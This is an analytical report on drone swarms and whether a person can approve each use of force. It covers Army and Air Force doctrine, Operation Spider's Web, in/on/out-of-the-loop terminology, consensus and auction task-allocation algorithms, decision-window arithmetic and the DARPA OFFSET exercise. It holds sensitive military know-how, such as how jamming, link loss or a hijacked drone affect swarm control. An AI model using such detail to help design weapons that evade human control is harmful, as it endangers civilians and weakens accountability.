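# Drone swarms, machine-speed engagements and the limits of human approval for each attack

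## What it means to approve each engagement

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed vehicles that share information and divide tasks among themselves without a command to each vehicle. Armed forces want swarms to search large areas and overwhelm air defences, and they are also building defences that can shoot at many drones arriving at about the same time. In both cases, software can produce decisions to fire faster than a person can judge them one by one. This makes it harder to meet the old expectation that a person approves each attack before it happens. The strict form of that expectation, per-engagement authorization, requires a person to approve every engagement beforehand. An engagement is one use of force by one weapon against one target.

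### One engagement, start to finish

*ATP 3-01.81* (2023), a U.S. Army manual on defence against drones, describes what should happen when a soldier on watch near an Army position sees a single small object flying towards it. The sighting counts as detection. A radar or microphone might have detected the drone earlier, and the manual recommends mixing sensors because no single type works every time. The soldier radios a warning while the unit tracks the drone, combining reports of its position until they show a path.

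Somebody then has to identify the drone, which is hard partly because both sides may fly the same model. A unit can identify it by procedure, checking whether it keeps to the heights, headings and times that friendly aircraft use, or by observing features such as its size, rotors, payload and signals. Observation is the manual's preferred method, but units are expected to combine the two.

The next step is "decide", which the manual splits into two decisions. The first is whether there is a need to engage at all. If there is, the second is what to use, such as gunfire, a net, a microwave beam or perhaps a cyber attack. A weapon acts only after both decisions. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, which deals with targets in general, ends its own sequence by assessing what the attack did. Officers call that sequence (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess)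 the kill chain.

A human gives approval at the first of the Army's two decisions, after identification and before firing. Every step before that can be automatic. A person may approve a shot based on a track and a label that software produced, without seeing the drone, so the approval is only as reliable as the label. The earlier steps also take time. The decision window is the time left for human judgment between detection and the last moment at which the weapon can act.

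In 2003 the time available to approve a strike could be generous. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) recounts that a report placed Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighbourhood at about 2 p.m. on 7 April. A B-1 bomber changed course to attack at 2:48, most of an hour later, and by 3 p.m. there was a large crater at the target. Time to deliberate helps, but it doesn't correct a bad report, and the strike missed Hussein, whom American soldiers captured alive that December.

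The person who approves an attack does not have to be senior and can be the same person who fires. Under the Army manual, the unit's commander decides whether to use small arms against a drone, but a soldier on watch who carries a counter-drone weapon may use it within the rules of engagement, the standing directives on when force is permissible. In the Air Force, approval is spread over days, with detailed planning of a day's air missions generally beginning 72 hours ahead. The joint force commander approves the planned missions, and the authority to engage then passes down to the crews. "A human approved this attack" can therefore refer to a headquarters decision from earlier in the week, a pilot's decision at the moment of release, or both. For unplanned targets, the whole process may have to fit into minutes, so the Air Force settles as much as possible beforehand, including priorities,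 rules of engagement and "kill boxes", areas marked out in advance for coordinating attacks.

### What counts as a swarm

All this is manageable with one drone and one decision, but it becomes difficult with many. Coordination matters more than size in making a group of drones a swarm. *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, defines swarms as multi-robot systems whose members coordinate their actions to work collectively towards a goal. Each machine runs its own copy of the algorithm and reacts to its surroundings and, usually, to its neighbours. Experts disagree on the minimum size, with some accepting two machines as a swarm and others wanting at least 40.

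At the 2018 Winter Olympics, Intel flew 1,218 drones in a light show, a record at the time. An external computer commanded each drone along its path, and the drones made no decisions of their own. All the coordination came from the choreography. In a salvo, the military counterpart, people time many weapons to arrive together, and each flies its own mission regardless of what happens to the rest. When 13 crudely built drones attacked two Russian bases in Syria one night in January 2018, some Western media reported the first swarm attack. Air & Space Magazine's *When is a Drone Swarm Not a Swarm?* preferred "loose formation". Verbruggen (2021), in *Drone swarms*, similarly corrects reports that a Turkish "swarm" struck a Syrian convoy, explaining that it consisted of several remotely controlled aircraft. She adds that the difference is hard to see from outside because one application can now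 send commands to many drones at once, even though the drones exchange nothing with each other.

The distinction between a true swarm and other coordinated drones may hardly matter to a defender. The Joint Air Power Competence Centre's *Defining the Swarm* (2022), written to help NATO agree on a term, observes that someone under attack cannot see whether coordinated movement comes from collective intelligence, a script or a room full of pilots. It advises treating vehicles that seem to operate together as a swarm unless proven otherwise. That is sensible for a defender who has to shoot them down, and whose time to decide depends on how many drones arrive and how fast. But the word "swarm" tends to conflate this problem with the question of who decided on the attack. The answer to that question depends on how the attacking drones work internally, so it requires the stricter definition.

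### Operation Spider's Web

Ukraine's attack on Russian bomber bases on 1 June 2025 is a good test of the definition because it was as large as a swarm attack but did not use swarm technology. The Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) had smuggled small drones into Russia inside wooden cabins, which trucks carried to places near the airfields. The roofs opened by remote control and the drones flew out. That evening President Zelenskyy said the attack had used 117 drones, "with a corresponding number of drone operators involved" (President of Ukraine, *A Brilliant Operation Was Carried Out on Enemy Territory*, 2025). Three weeks later the SBU's head, Vasyl Malyuk, told journalists that the pilots had come to a control point at five on the morning of the attack and handed over their phones. He said each pilot then received a particular aircraft as a target, with a model of the terrain around it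 (Interfax-Ukraine, *SBU chief on 'Operation Spiderweb'*, 2025).

In Operation Spider's Web, Ukrainian pilots controlled the drones through Russia's mobile phone networks, according to CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, and an open-source autopilot kept the drones steady when the signal lagged. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. The defence-intelligence firm Janes compared video with satellite images in *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) and counted 12 aircraft destroyed, two damaged and eight possibly damaged.

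In these accounts, no drone hands a task to another. People divided up the work before take-off, so this was a coordinated attack by many piloted drones and doesn't meet the definition of a swarm. It also shows how many people an attacker needs to authorize each engagement at scale. The attackers could make more than a hundred decisions at once because they had about as many trained people to make them. On this model, a force that wants to make a thousand such decisions at once needs a thousand pilots.

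The Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU releases unique footage of special operation ‘Spider Web’* reports that some drones lost their signal, switched to a pre-planned route using AI, and set off their warheads automatically on contact with a specific target. CSIS found no public confirmation of autonomous strikes. The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, since following a route to an aircraft that a person has already picked is very different from choosing the aircraft. Still, the human decision for those drones came before they lost their signal, so nobody could take a last look and call off the attack.

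### In, on and out of the loop

Lawyers and officers have terms for these differences. With a human in the loop, the system cannot fire until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system fires unless a person stops it in time. With a human out of the loop, it fires without approval or supervision. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, finds an early use of "human in the loop" in a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA, which sorted control systems only into those with a human in the loop and those without; the "on the loop" category came later.

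The practical difference between "in the loop" and "on the loop" appears when an operator doesn't respond because they are overloaded, distracted or cut off. A system with an operator in the loop holds fire until it has approval, so the likely failure is that a target gets through. If the operator is on the loop, the system fires unless the operator stops it, and it is likely to hit something that a more attentive operator would have spared. Per-engagement authorization puts the operator in the loop, and it fails by being too slow.

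The labels "in the loop," "on the loop" and "out of the loop" describe ways of using a weapon, and one weapon can move between them. DiNapoli cites a system that can work in any of the three modes, as its operator prefers. With the Spider's Web drones, a pilot steered until the connection dropped and then the software carried on, so the change of mode didn't depend on anyone's preference. A description of a weapon as "human in the loop" should therefore specify the mode in which this is true and what happens when the link fails.

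Whether an operator is in the loop also depends on which process the loop refers to. DiNapoli, a U.S. Army lawyer, uses the example of adaptive cruise control, which holds a car's speed and its distance from the car ahead. A driver who steers and switches the system on and off is in the loop if the process is driving, but only on the loop if the process is keeping distance. Swarms create the same ambiguity. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe an operator who picks a target and authorizes the swarm as a whole to attack, after which the swarm works out which of its members should strike, based on factors such as proximity and payload. The operator is in the loop for the choice of target but has approved the individual weapons' attacks only as a batch. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, the former head of NATO, goes further and counts a person who gives only the initial order as out of the loop.

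DiNapoli concludes that the Pentagon should drop the "loop" vocabulary altogether, partly because it sets no standard for how good the human involvement has to be. That is a serious weakness, but the vocabulary's ambiguity is easy to fix by always defining the loop as a single engagement. By that definition, an operator who releases fifty drones against fifty vehicles with one command has given one authorization for fifty engagements, however the system is marketed. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli think human control of swarms has to shift from the unit to the group, because steering every member would be impossible and would defeat the purpose of having a swarm.

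### Why anyone wants approval for every shot

The simplest reason to have a person approve each engagement is that identification can be wrong. A person may know something the sensors don't show, for instance that a neighbouring platoon launched a drone of the same model ten minutes ago. Where time permits, Air Force doctrine is to identify the target's type and, if possible, its intent, as well as whether it is friend or foe. Each of these steps is another chance to notice a mistake before the weapon fires.

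Attacking a correctly identified target can still be wrong. A hostile drone may be above a street full of people, for example. The Air Force calls this further check target validation. It covers whether the target still serves the commander's objectives, whether attacking it fits the rules of engagement and the law of war, and how the attack would affect friendly operations nearby. Brian Burridge, a British air chief marshal whom DiNapoli quotes, linked this check to a commander's legal duty to weigh harm to civilians against military gain, and said the expectation is that "the human at the end of the delivery chain makes the last assessment". Much of this judgment depends on facts that change between planning and firing, which is why people want it made late.

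Approval also gives an investigator somebody to question. In the Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026), Burak Oktenli compares swarm designs on this point. In a small team where each drone engages only on its own confirmation, the record shows who confirmed what. In a large package that succeeds when enough drones get through, responsibility spreads over the whole group, and no single drone's conduct can settle whether the attack was lawful. If a lead drone coordinates the others, investigators ask whether the person who set its parameters understood what the followers would do. Engineers and commanders choose the design long before the flight, and if it doesn't call for a human decision, investigators can't find one afterwards.

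All these reasons assume that the person has evidence to examine and time to examine it. Ukraine's Avengers software, which picks out enemy equipment in drone and camera footage, can identify up to 12,000 items a week, and people still validate the targets. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* warns that tired analysts may end up rubber-stamping what they can no longer re-examine. Analysts who approve targets this way don't catch errors or consider context. Their approval still gives others someone to blame, which is arguably worse than having no approval if that person never had a real choice.

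Waiting for approval can also kill people. Ukraine designed its Octopus interceptor to destroy incoming drones under rules that people set beforehand, without a human decision on each intercept. The Cipher Brief argues that requiring individual approvals during a mass attack could cause more deaths than it prevents. This argument is strongest for defence against incoming uncrewed machines and applies much less easily to attacks on people or vehicles on the ground.

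American officials have shifted on human approval. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, of the Pentagon's office for countering small drones, told reporters that the rules still required a human in the loop. By 2024 Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, doubted that a human could still be in the loop for every autonomous decision.

If people cannot approve every shot, they can exercise judgment at other points. In oversight by policy, they decide in advance which targets the system may engage, under which conditions and in which mode. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons is an example. In oversight by boundary, they set limits of area, time, number and target type that the system cannot exceed. In post-hoc audit, they review the recorded decisions and their effects afterward to correct the system and assign responsibility.

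## How a swarm divides its tasks, and how long that takes

Drones in a swarm with no central controller have to agree on shared quantities, such as the wind speed or the centre of their formation, and on which drone does which task. Engineers usually handle shared quantities by averaging and tasks by auction. Both methods run in rounds of messages, so multiplying the number of rounds by the length of each gives a time to compare with how long a person needs to approve an attack.

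### Averaging with neighbours

Each drone starts with its own estimate of the quantity and repeatedly moves it towards the estimates of its neighbours, meaning the drones it can exchange messages with. Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray (2007), in *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, write the rule in a form equivalent to

x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) + ε Σ (x_j(t) − x_i(t))

Here x_i(t) is drone i's estimate after t rounds, the sum runs over its neighbours j, and the step size ε sets how far an estimate moves in one round.

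Suppose three drones fly in a line and estimate the height of a smoke layer at 100, 130 and 190 metres. The middle drone exchanges messages with both of the others, which are out of range of each other. With a step size ε of 0.25, the estimates are 107.5, 137.5 and 175 after one round, and 115, 139.4 and 165.6 after two. Their average stays at 140, and all three approach it even though the outer drones never communicate directly. The step size must be smaller than one divided by the largest number of neighbours any drone has (so below 0.5 here), or the estimates can swing back and forth without settling.

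How fast the drones settle depends on the network's algebraic connectivity, written λ2. This is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian, a matrix with each drone's number of neighbours on the diagonal and −1 for every link. λ2 is zero if the network has split into separate parts and small if only a few links hold the parts together. For a small enough step size ε, each round multiplies the remaining disagreement by at most 1 − ελ2. The line of three drones has λ2 = 1, so the factor is 0.75, and cutting the disagreement to a hundredth of its starting size takes about 16 rounds. Adding a link between the outer two drones raises λ2 to 3 and lowers the factor to 0.25, so four rounds are enough.

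The placement of links can matter more than their number. Olfati-Saber and colleagues compared two networks, each with 100 members and 300 links. One linked members only to their nearest neighbours. The other, a "small-world" network, also linked some distant members and reached agreement about 22 times faster. A network with only nearest-neighbour links needed 20 neighbours per member, instead of six, to match that speed.

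Averaging can be slow. One of their 20-member examples, with members scattered at random, has λ2 = 0.25, although its best-connected member has eight neighbours. With a step of 0.1, it would need about 180 rounds to reduce disagreement to a hundredth of its initial level. At a tenth of a second per round, that takes 18 seconds, long enough for a person to make a decision. Adding a hub that exchanges messages with every member would speed up the averaging, but networks with hubs tolerate less message delay before the averaging becomes unstable. A ground station linked to every drone would be such a hub if it took part in the averaging.

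The same mathematics gives an operator an easy way to steer the swarm. If one drone holds its value fixed, all the others drift towards it, so a person can set a heading or speed for the whole swarm through that drone. An intruder who controls one drone can do the same. If two drones hold different values fixed, the swarm never agrees.

### Dividing tasks by auction

Averaging doesn't help a swarm divide up work, because each task has to go to one drone or another. *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) describes a standard method, the consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA), which is designed to work without an auctioneer and alternates between two phases.

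In the bidding phase, each drone calculates how much each task would add to the value of its current plan. It picks the task that adds most, provided its bid beats the highest bid it has on record, and repeats this until its list of tasks (its "bundle") is full or it can't win any more. In the conflict-resolution phase, neighbours exchange their records of the highest bid for each task, which drone made it and how recent the information is. A drone that finds it has been outbid on a task gives up that task and every task it added afterwards, because it valued the later ones assuming it would also do the lost one. Then it bids again.

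In this example, three drones, A, B and C, are looking for a lost hiker in a quarry, a wood and a marsh. B is between A and C, which are out of each other's range. Each drone can take on up to two areas. The table gives the value of each area to each drone if the drone searches it first. If the drone searches it second, the area is worth half as much.

| Drone | Quarry | Wood | Marsh |
|---|---|---|---|
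| A | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| B | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 7 | 5 |

Before any messages, A bids 10 for the quarry and 4 for the wood, B bids 9 for the quarry and 3 for the marsh, and C bids 7 for the wood and 2.5 for the marsh. In the first exchange, B receives A's bid of 10, gives up the quarry and withdraws its bid for the marsh. B can now go to the marsh first, so it bids 6 for it. C drops the marsh because B's earlier bid of 3 was higher than its own. A keeps the wood on its list because C's bid of 7 has only reached B. In the second exchange, B passes that bid on to A, and A drops the wood. After two exchanges, A has the quarry, B the marsh and C the wood.

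Choi and colleagues proved that the number of rounds is at most the number of tasks (or the total number the bundles can hold, if that is smaller) multiplied by the number of hops between the two drones farthest apart. For the hiker, that is three times two, or six rounds. The proof assumes that the drones exchange messages in step over links that don't change, and that taking on one task never makes another more valuable to the same drone. The last assumption would fail if searching the quarry first made the same drone's search of the wood more useful, for instance because tracks lead from one to the other.

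They also proved that the total value is at least 50% of the best possible if that condition on values holds and the drones score tasks from accurate information. Bidding can lose value when, for example, two drones can each search only one area. Drone A would score 10 at the quarry and 9 at the wood, while drone B would score 9 at the quarry and nothing at the wood, which it can't reach before dark. A wins the quarry, so the total is 10, but sending A to the wood and B to the quarry would have scored 18. If the drones have inconsistent information, the algorithm can still give each task to only one drone, but the 50% guarantee no longer applies.

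Half of the optimum is the minimum, and actual results are usually much better. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) describes a newer method in which robots bid for clusters of nearby tasks. It beat CBBA by more than ten percentage points and stayed above roughly 90% of the optimum. These figures all measure how well the swarm maximizes the score its designers wrote. A swarm can divide its tasks perfectly even if half of them are mistakes, so good allocation doesn't replace a person's check on the targets.

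### From rounds to seconds

Suppose that one round, including onboard calculations, takes a tenth of a second, and that a person needs ten seconds, or 100 rounds, to look at an image and approve or refuse. The three search drones then finish in 0.2 seconds and can't take longer than 0.6. These results scale with both assumptions.

A larger swarm can have a smaller lead over a human. With 20 drones, 40 search areas and five hops between the farthest drones, an auction can take up to 200 rounds, or 20 seconds, which is as long as two human decisions. Auctions tend to finish well before that. The clustered auction settled within 14 rounds in every configuration tested, which would be 1.4 seconds here. A person would need 400 seconds to approve the 40 areas one at a time. Approving the whole plan would take ten seconds if they could take it in at a glance, which is doubtful with 40 entries.

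The plan may also change while the person is reading it. Drones bid again when one of them fails or a new task appears, which could happen many times in ten seconds. Either the drones must keep to the old plan until the person answers, or the person must approve something that still applies after tasks are reallocated, such as "search the quarry" instead of "drone A searches the quarry". Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe the second arrangement for weapons, where a person approves the target and the swarm chooses the drone. That seems reasonable if the drones carry the same warhead and approach in similar ways. If they don't, the expected harm to bystanders may depend on which drone wins the auction.

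In *HECTOR* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), the operator can approve teams together with their tasks, add or cancel missions, change priorities and deadlines, and move robots between missions, while the software handles the details within each team. In a simulation, 80 robots completed 30 tasks made up of 450 subtasks. If each approval took ten seconds, an operator would need five minutes to approve all the tasks and 75 minutes to approve all the subtasks.

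### When messages don't arrive

Random message loss slows a swarm less than one might expect. If drones repeat their messages every round and a quarter of the messages are lost, a message takes 1.3 rounds on average to cross one link. At 90% loss it takes ten rounds, or one second. Relaying messages reduces the delay, especially when losses are high. *Transmitter-Selection aided Adaptive Consensus-Based Data Sharing for UAV Swarms* compared letting only the drone that produced the data send it with letting every drone that received the data pass it on. At 75% and 90% loss, relaying was faster and used less traffic overall. At 25% loss, it was only slightly faster and used much more traffic.

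More seriously, lost messages can keep drones from agreeing on who does which task. In *Performance of the asynchronous consensus based bundle algorithm in lossy network environments*, Rantanen, Modares and colleagues (2018) ran a version of CBBA that doesn't need synchronized rounds on an emulated drone network with realistic losses. Sometimes several drones took the same task or none took it, especially as the numbers of drones and tasks grew. A duplicated search task wastes some battery, but a duplicated attack could mean that two drones carry out an engagement that a person approved only once. An approval that names a single drone would prevent this, but a person would have to approve again whenever the task moved to another drone.

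Message loss also changes how far ahead a swarm should plan. Lott and Honary (2026), in *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications*, simulated four robots that had to visit ten targets. With perfect links, raising the maximum bundle from one task to twelve cut the asynchronous algorithm's total travel by 19%, though the last robot finished later. When a quarter of the messages were lost, total travel rose by 19.7% with one-task bundles and by 64.7% with the longest ones, and the best maximum fell from twelve tasks to two. They attribute this to long bundles leaving more outdated commitments for the robots to sort out. A person who approves a long plan over a bad link probably has the same problem, since more of the plan can be out of date by the time the approval arrives.

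Not every algorithm reacts in this way. In one that Lott and Honary tested, each robot predicts the whole team's allocation for itself, and the algorithm still did best with long bundles when messages were lost. Otte, Kuhlman and Sofge found in *Auctions for multi-robot task allocation in communication limited environments* (2020) that auctions that perform alike over perfect links can degrade differently as the links get worse. A swarm that passed its tests on a test range with good links may therefore divide its tasks in battle in a way that differs from what a commander approved on the basis of those tests.

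Jamming probably disrupts a swarm more than any of these figures suggest. Lott and Honary dropped each message independently, so the next one usually got through, and they warn that bursts of loss could give different results. A jammer can silence a whole area for minutes. Averaging still works when links come and go, as long as the links that work at some point during each period together connect the whole swarm. If the swarm stays split, its parts can't agree except by luck.

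Liu and Zhang (2026), in *CC-OPI*, studied a swarm that may be split into groups without radio contact for much of its mission. Their simulated rescue drones have a radio range of only 250 metres and form these separate groups, or "information islands", so two drones can go to one victim and none to another. Their algorithm discourages drones from taking tasks far from their own region, so the groups conflict less often even when they can't exchange messages. It completed about 80% of tasks, about seven percentage points more than CBBA's rules did under the same conditions.

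Two details of this work matter for human control. Some older methods handle a new task by halting the whole swarm until it agrees on a new plan, but Liu and Zhang point out that the signal to halt can't reach an isolated group. An operator's order to stop can't reach that group either. Liu and Zhang's own algorithm also protects a drone's final approach from reassignment, because switching late wastes the distance already travelled. That is sensible for a drone carrying medicine, but designers of an armed drone would have to make sure that a human cancellation could override the protection, at least while the drone can still turn away.

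### Where a person could decide, and at what cost

An auction assigns targets to drones. A separate rule can determine whether the group attacks at all, and this rule differs between the three swarm designs that Burak Oktenli compares for the Lieber Institute. The delay a person would add also differs greatly between the designs, even if the person takes ten seconds per decision in all three.

If every drone must meet its own threshold before the group engages, each threshold can include a human approval. If an approval takes ten seconds on average, one operator who approves six drones in turn adds about a minute. Six operators working at the same time are faster, but the group has to wait for the slowest, who takes about 25 seconds on average if decision times vary widely (following an exponential distribution, say). The group could instead treat one person's approval as a seventh threshold,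 which adds only about ten seconds, but then one decision covers six engagements. All these versions keep a person in the loop, so the drones hold fire if the link fails.

Human approval is harder to fit into an attack by a large package of drones when only enough of them need to get through. Someone can approve the whole package before launch, which adds no delay in flight but can't account for changes on the way. Approving each of 40 drones as it nears its target would take one operator 400 seconds, and most of the drones would have to circle while they waited. Even if ten hits are enough, the operator can't save time by approving only ten drones, because nobody knows in advance which ones will survive.

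Refusing one attack in such a package may also fail to spare the target. If the operator stops one drone and the swarm divides its targets by auction, the next-highest bidder may take over the target. To spare it, the operator has to remove it from the task list of every drone, including drones that are out of contact.

If a swarm has a leader and followers, as analysts have often said of Russian long-range strike packages, a person can approve the leader's decision once. This adds ten seconds, plus half a second to pass the order on over five hops, whether there are four followers or 40. No other arrangement includes a human decision in a large attack with so little delay. But that decision approves 40 engagements as a batch, on evidence that may come from the leader's sensors alone, and Oktenli notes that if someone misleads the leader, the error passes to every follower. Checking the followers'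 targets separately would bring the delay back to 400 seconds.

Calling off the attack through the leader is just as fast if the followers can still receive its orders. A follower that has lost contact will carry on with its last order unless its designers made it abort when the link drops. A force that expects jamming has a strong reason not to include that feature, because the enemy could then stop the attack by jamming the link.

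## How many engagements one person can authorize

To meaningfully approve an engagement, a person needs a working link to the weapon, time to decide, and enough attention to judge that particular target. Jamming can cut the link, but a person can run out of time or attention even when the link works. How soon that happens depends on a few quantities that a planner can estimate beforehand.

### The decision window

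A defender can calculate the decision window, W, as follows:

W = d/v − t_i − t_w

Here d is the drones' distance when a sensor first detects them, v is their speed, t_i is the time it takes to confirm the detection and identify the tracks, and t_w is the time the weapon needs to act.

Suppose a radar detects 40 drones 3 kilometres from a base, flying towards it at 30 metres per second. They will arrive in 100 seconds. Identification takes 20 seconds and an interceptor needs 30 seconds to reach its drone, which leaves 50 seconds for approving attacks. A person who needs 10 seconds per decision can decide on five of the 40 drones. Deciding on all of them takes eight people, provided that all eight are on watch when the attack comes and no two of them assess the same drone.

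One of the 40 tracks may be a friendly aircraft, which is a large part of the reason for requiring human approval. An operator who can check only five tracks, picked at random, has a one-in-eight chance of checking that one. If the operator is in the loop, the system holds fire on the other 35 tracks, and at least 34 hostile drones get through. If the operator is on the loop, the system fires at those 35, and there is a seven-in-eight chance that the friendly aircraft is among them. The operator could also approve all 40 as a batch, but then the system would fire at the friendly aircraft too. Software can put the tracks with the least certain classifications at the top of the list. This helps if the friendly aircraft's classification is uncertain, but not if the software has labelled it hostile with high confidence.

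The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Decision window | Judgments per person | People needed for all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 s | 5 | 8 |
| Detection at 6 km | 150 s | 15 | 3 |
| Detection at 2 km | 17 s | 1 | 40 |
| Drones fly at 50 m/s | 10 s | 1 | 40 |
| Drones fly at 60 m/s | 0 s | 0 | No number is enough |
| Weapon acts in 10 s | 70 s | 7 | 6 |
| Each judgment takes 5 s | 50 s | 10 | 4 |

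Identification and interception take 50 seconds no matter how long the drones are in flight, so changes in detection range or drone speed disproportionately affect the time left for a person to decide. Doubling the range triples that time, and doubling the speed eliminates it. For one person to judge all 40 drones, the radar would have to detect them 13.5 kilometres away.

The formula leaves out several things. An interceptor launched late meets its drone nearer the base and flies for less than 30 seconds, which lengthens the window for the last few decisions. If the defenders want time for another shot after a miss, they have 30 seconds less to make decisions, and one person can decide on only two drones. If delay on the link adds a second to each judgment, and the operator can't start on the next track in the meantime, the number of decisions falls from five to four.

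### Queue load and fan-out

In the scenario, every drone arrives at once. When targets arrive in a stream, queue load is a more useful measure. It is the average number of new targets per second multiplied by the seconds each decision takes. If a target arrives every 20 seconds and each decision takes ten seconds, the load is 0.5 and the operator is busy half the time. If the load is above 1, the backlog grows for as long as the stream lasts. At ten seconds per decision, forty drones in a 50-second window give a load of 8, which again means eight people.

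A load below 1 doesn't guarantee that each decision comes in time, because targets bunch together. Suppose that targets arrive at random, that decision times follow an exponential distribution with an average of ten seconds, and that each decision is due within 50 seconds of the target's arrival. At a load of 0.5, about 8% of decisions come too late. At a load of 0.8, about 37% do, even though the operator is idle for a fifth of the time.

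*Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on training robots with occasional human help, contains a civilian version of this calculation. One robot needed 42 seconds of help during a 1,365-second run of a test-tube task. Ten such robots would keep a shared operator busy 31% of the time on average, but according to the paper, this average puts no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times. If all ten needed their 42 seconds at the same moment, the last would wait more than six minutes. Unlike these robots, an incoming drone can't be paused until the operator is free.

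Fan-out is an estimate of how many robots one operator can look after by turns:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below some minimum, and interaction time is how long the operator spends on it each time. If a robot can work alone for 70 seconds and then needs ten seconds of attention, one operator can manage eight robots, a number called the fan-out. In the 40-drone scenario, an operator can leave a track alone for at most 40 seconds if each judgment takes ten, so the fan-out is five, the same answer as before.

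*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), which traces the formula to 2003 work by Olsen and Goodrich, applies it to robots of the same kind. The formula also assumes that the robots need attention at convenient times and that the operator loses nothing by switching between them. The last assumption is doubtful. *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, a mid-2000s review by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, cites experiments in which switching between tasks made people slower and less accurate, and in which merely considering a switch impaired performance.

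Measured limits on how many robots one person can control tend to fall around ten. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* cites earlier work in which one operator could command eight to twelve robots. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes a simulated search task in which the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight, although its own experiments suggest that some tasks have no such plateau. *FleetScape* (2026) used timings from three pilot studies to choose the size of a drone fleet. Sending a recharged drone back up took five seconds of the operator's attention, manual control took 38 and replanning a route took 51, and each drone needed one of these about every 263 seconds. Those timings imply that one operator could handle roughly nine to twelve drones.

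In a 2004 experiment on redirecting Tomahawk missiles in flight, operators performed significantly worse with 16 missiles than with eight or 12, whether new targets appeared every two minutes or every four. Cummings and colleagues use the experiment as the military example in their review, and report a similar decline beyond 16 aircraft in studies of air traffic control.

Most of the robots and drones in these studies needed routine help, and an operator who got to one late could usually make up for it. An operator can't correct an engagement afterwards, so the results don't show that one person can approve about ten attacks at a time. The results also depend on the operator giving each vehicle its own instructions. A commander who gives one order to a whole group spends far less time per vehicle, and the largest test of that approach used a swarm of more than 100.

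### The OFFSET exercise

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics program (OFFSET) to develop swarms for fighting in cities. The program's final field exercise took place in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can, based on a study of two people who took turns commanding one team's swarm of small ground robots and drones.

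The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the town, and gave orders as "tactics", such as surveying the outside of a building. Software chose nearby vehicles with the right equipment, and each vehicle planned its own route. The team prepared mission plans in advance so that one signal from the commander could start several tactics at once.

On the day official visitors came to watch, the team laid out 91 real vehicles. The commander began by launching a plan with eight tactics and deployed 74 different vehicles in the first 35 minutes. After the team added 30 simulated vehicles, the total deployed, real and simulated, reached 103, though not necessarily all moving at the same moment. In the largest launch, two days later, the team had 140 real vehicles and 50 simulated ones, but both commanders worked at once and split the area. Even a lone commander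 had help from people who swapped batteries, watched for safety problems and passed on instructions about which tactics to run.

An algorithm estimated the commanders' workload every five seconds on a scale from 0 to 100, using heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise. A score of 60 or more counted as overload. Over twelve shifts, 377 of 12,181 usable estimates reached that level, which amounts to about 31 minutes in 17 hours. Adams and colleagues give the share as 3.2%, although it works out to 3.1%.

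Their abstract nevertheless says that the commanders crossed the overload threshold "frequently". Both statements are true because the overload came in short bursts, spread over eight of the twelve shifts. During the 35 minutes when the visitors were watching, 16% of the estimates were in overload. The longest unbroken stretch came the following day, while the commander struggled with a failing network. It lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, long enough for five 50-second decision windows to pass. A low average over a whole shift is little reassurance, because commanders are most likely to be overloaded when many things happen at once, which is also when an attack would bring the most requests for approval.

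The workload estimates have weaknesses. No eye tracker fitted inside the headset, so the visual part came from a model of someone supervising a single aircraft. Stress also seems to have inflated the physical part. Both commanders had helped develop the system, belonged to the team since 2017 and used the interface for several hours a week. Soldiers with ordinary training might find the task harder.

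The commanders also had little need to judge what a target was. Printed tags, similar to QR codes, stood for enemies, civilians, bombs and other objects. A vehicle's camera read the tag, software looked up its number in a table, and a labeled icon appeared in the headset. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a system that had to recognize real objects might make more errors and give the commander more work. Commanders would usually have had no picture of the target to check a label against. The team had tried live video in earlier exercises but found it not very useful outdoors because the images were poor and bandwidth was limited.

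The design also assumed reliable, fast links. The mobile network failed repeatedly, and each time the team restarted the equipment or carried on with simulated vehicles, which wouldn't be possible in a battle. At one point the position data ran at least half a minute late, and a commander recalled, "We were flying blind." A drone flying at 30 metres per second travels 900 metres in half a minute.

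Choosing vehicles one at a time was the closest the exercise came to per-engagement authorization, and it went worst. One commander felt "red lined" when they couldn't trust the software to allocate vehicles and had to keep writing explicit orders. Once, they had to pick out the simulated drones from among real ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger staff on the launch area. Both commanders said that selecting individual vehicles added to their workload, and one called it "error prone". OFFSET is good evidence that one trained person can assign tasks to a hundred vehicles, but it is almost no evidence that one person can decide whether a hundred targets should be attacked.

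### Checking a label under time pressure

Software labels each of the 40 tracks before a person sees it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough independent checking, could make ten seconds of human judgment a weaker safeguard than it seems.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the experiment closest to this situation. In it, 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy, had seven or ten seconds per aircraft to tell friendly from enemy by the shape of the wings and tail. After answering, they usually received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answers. The comparison group was 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

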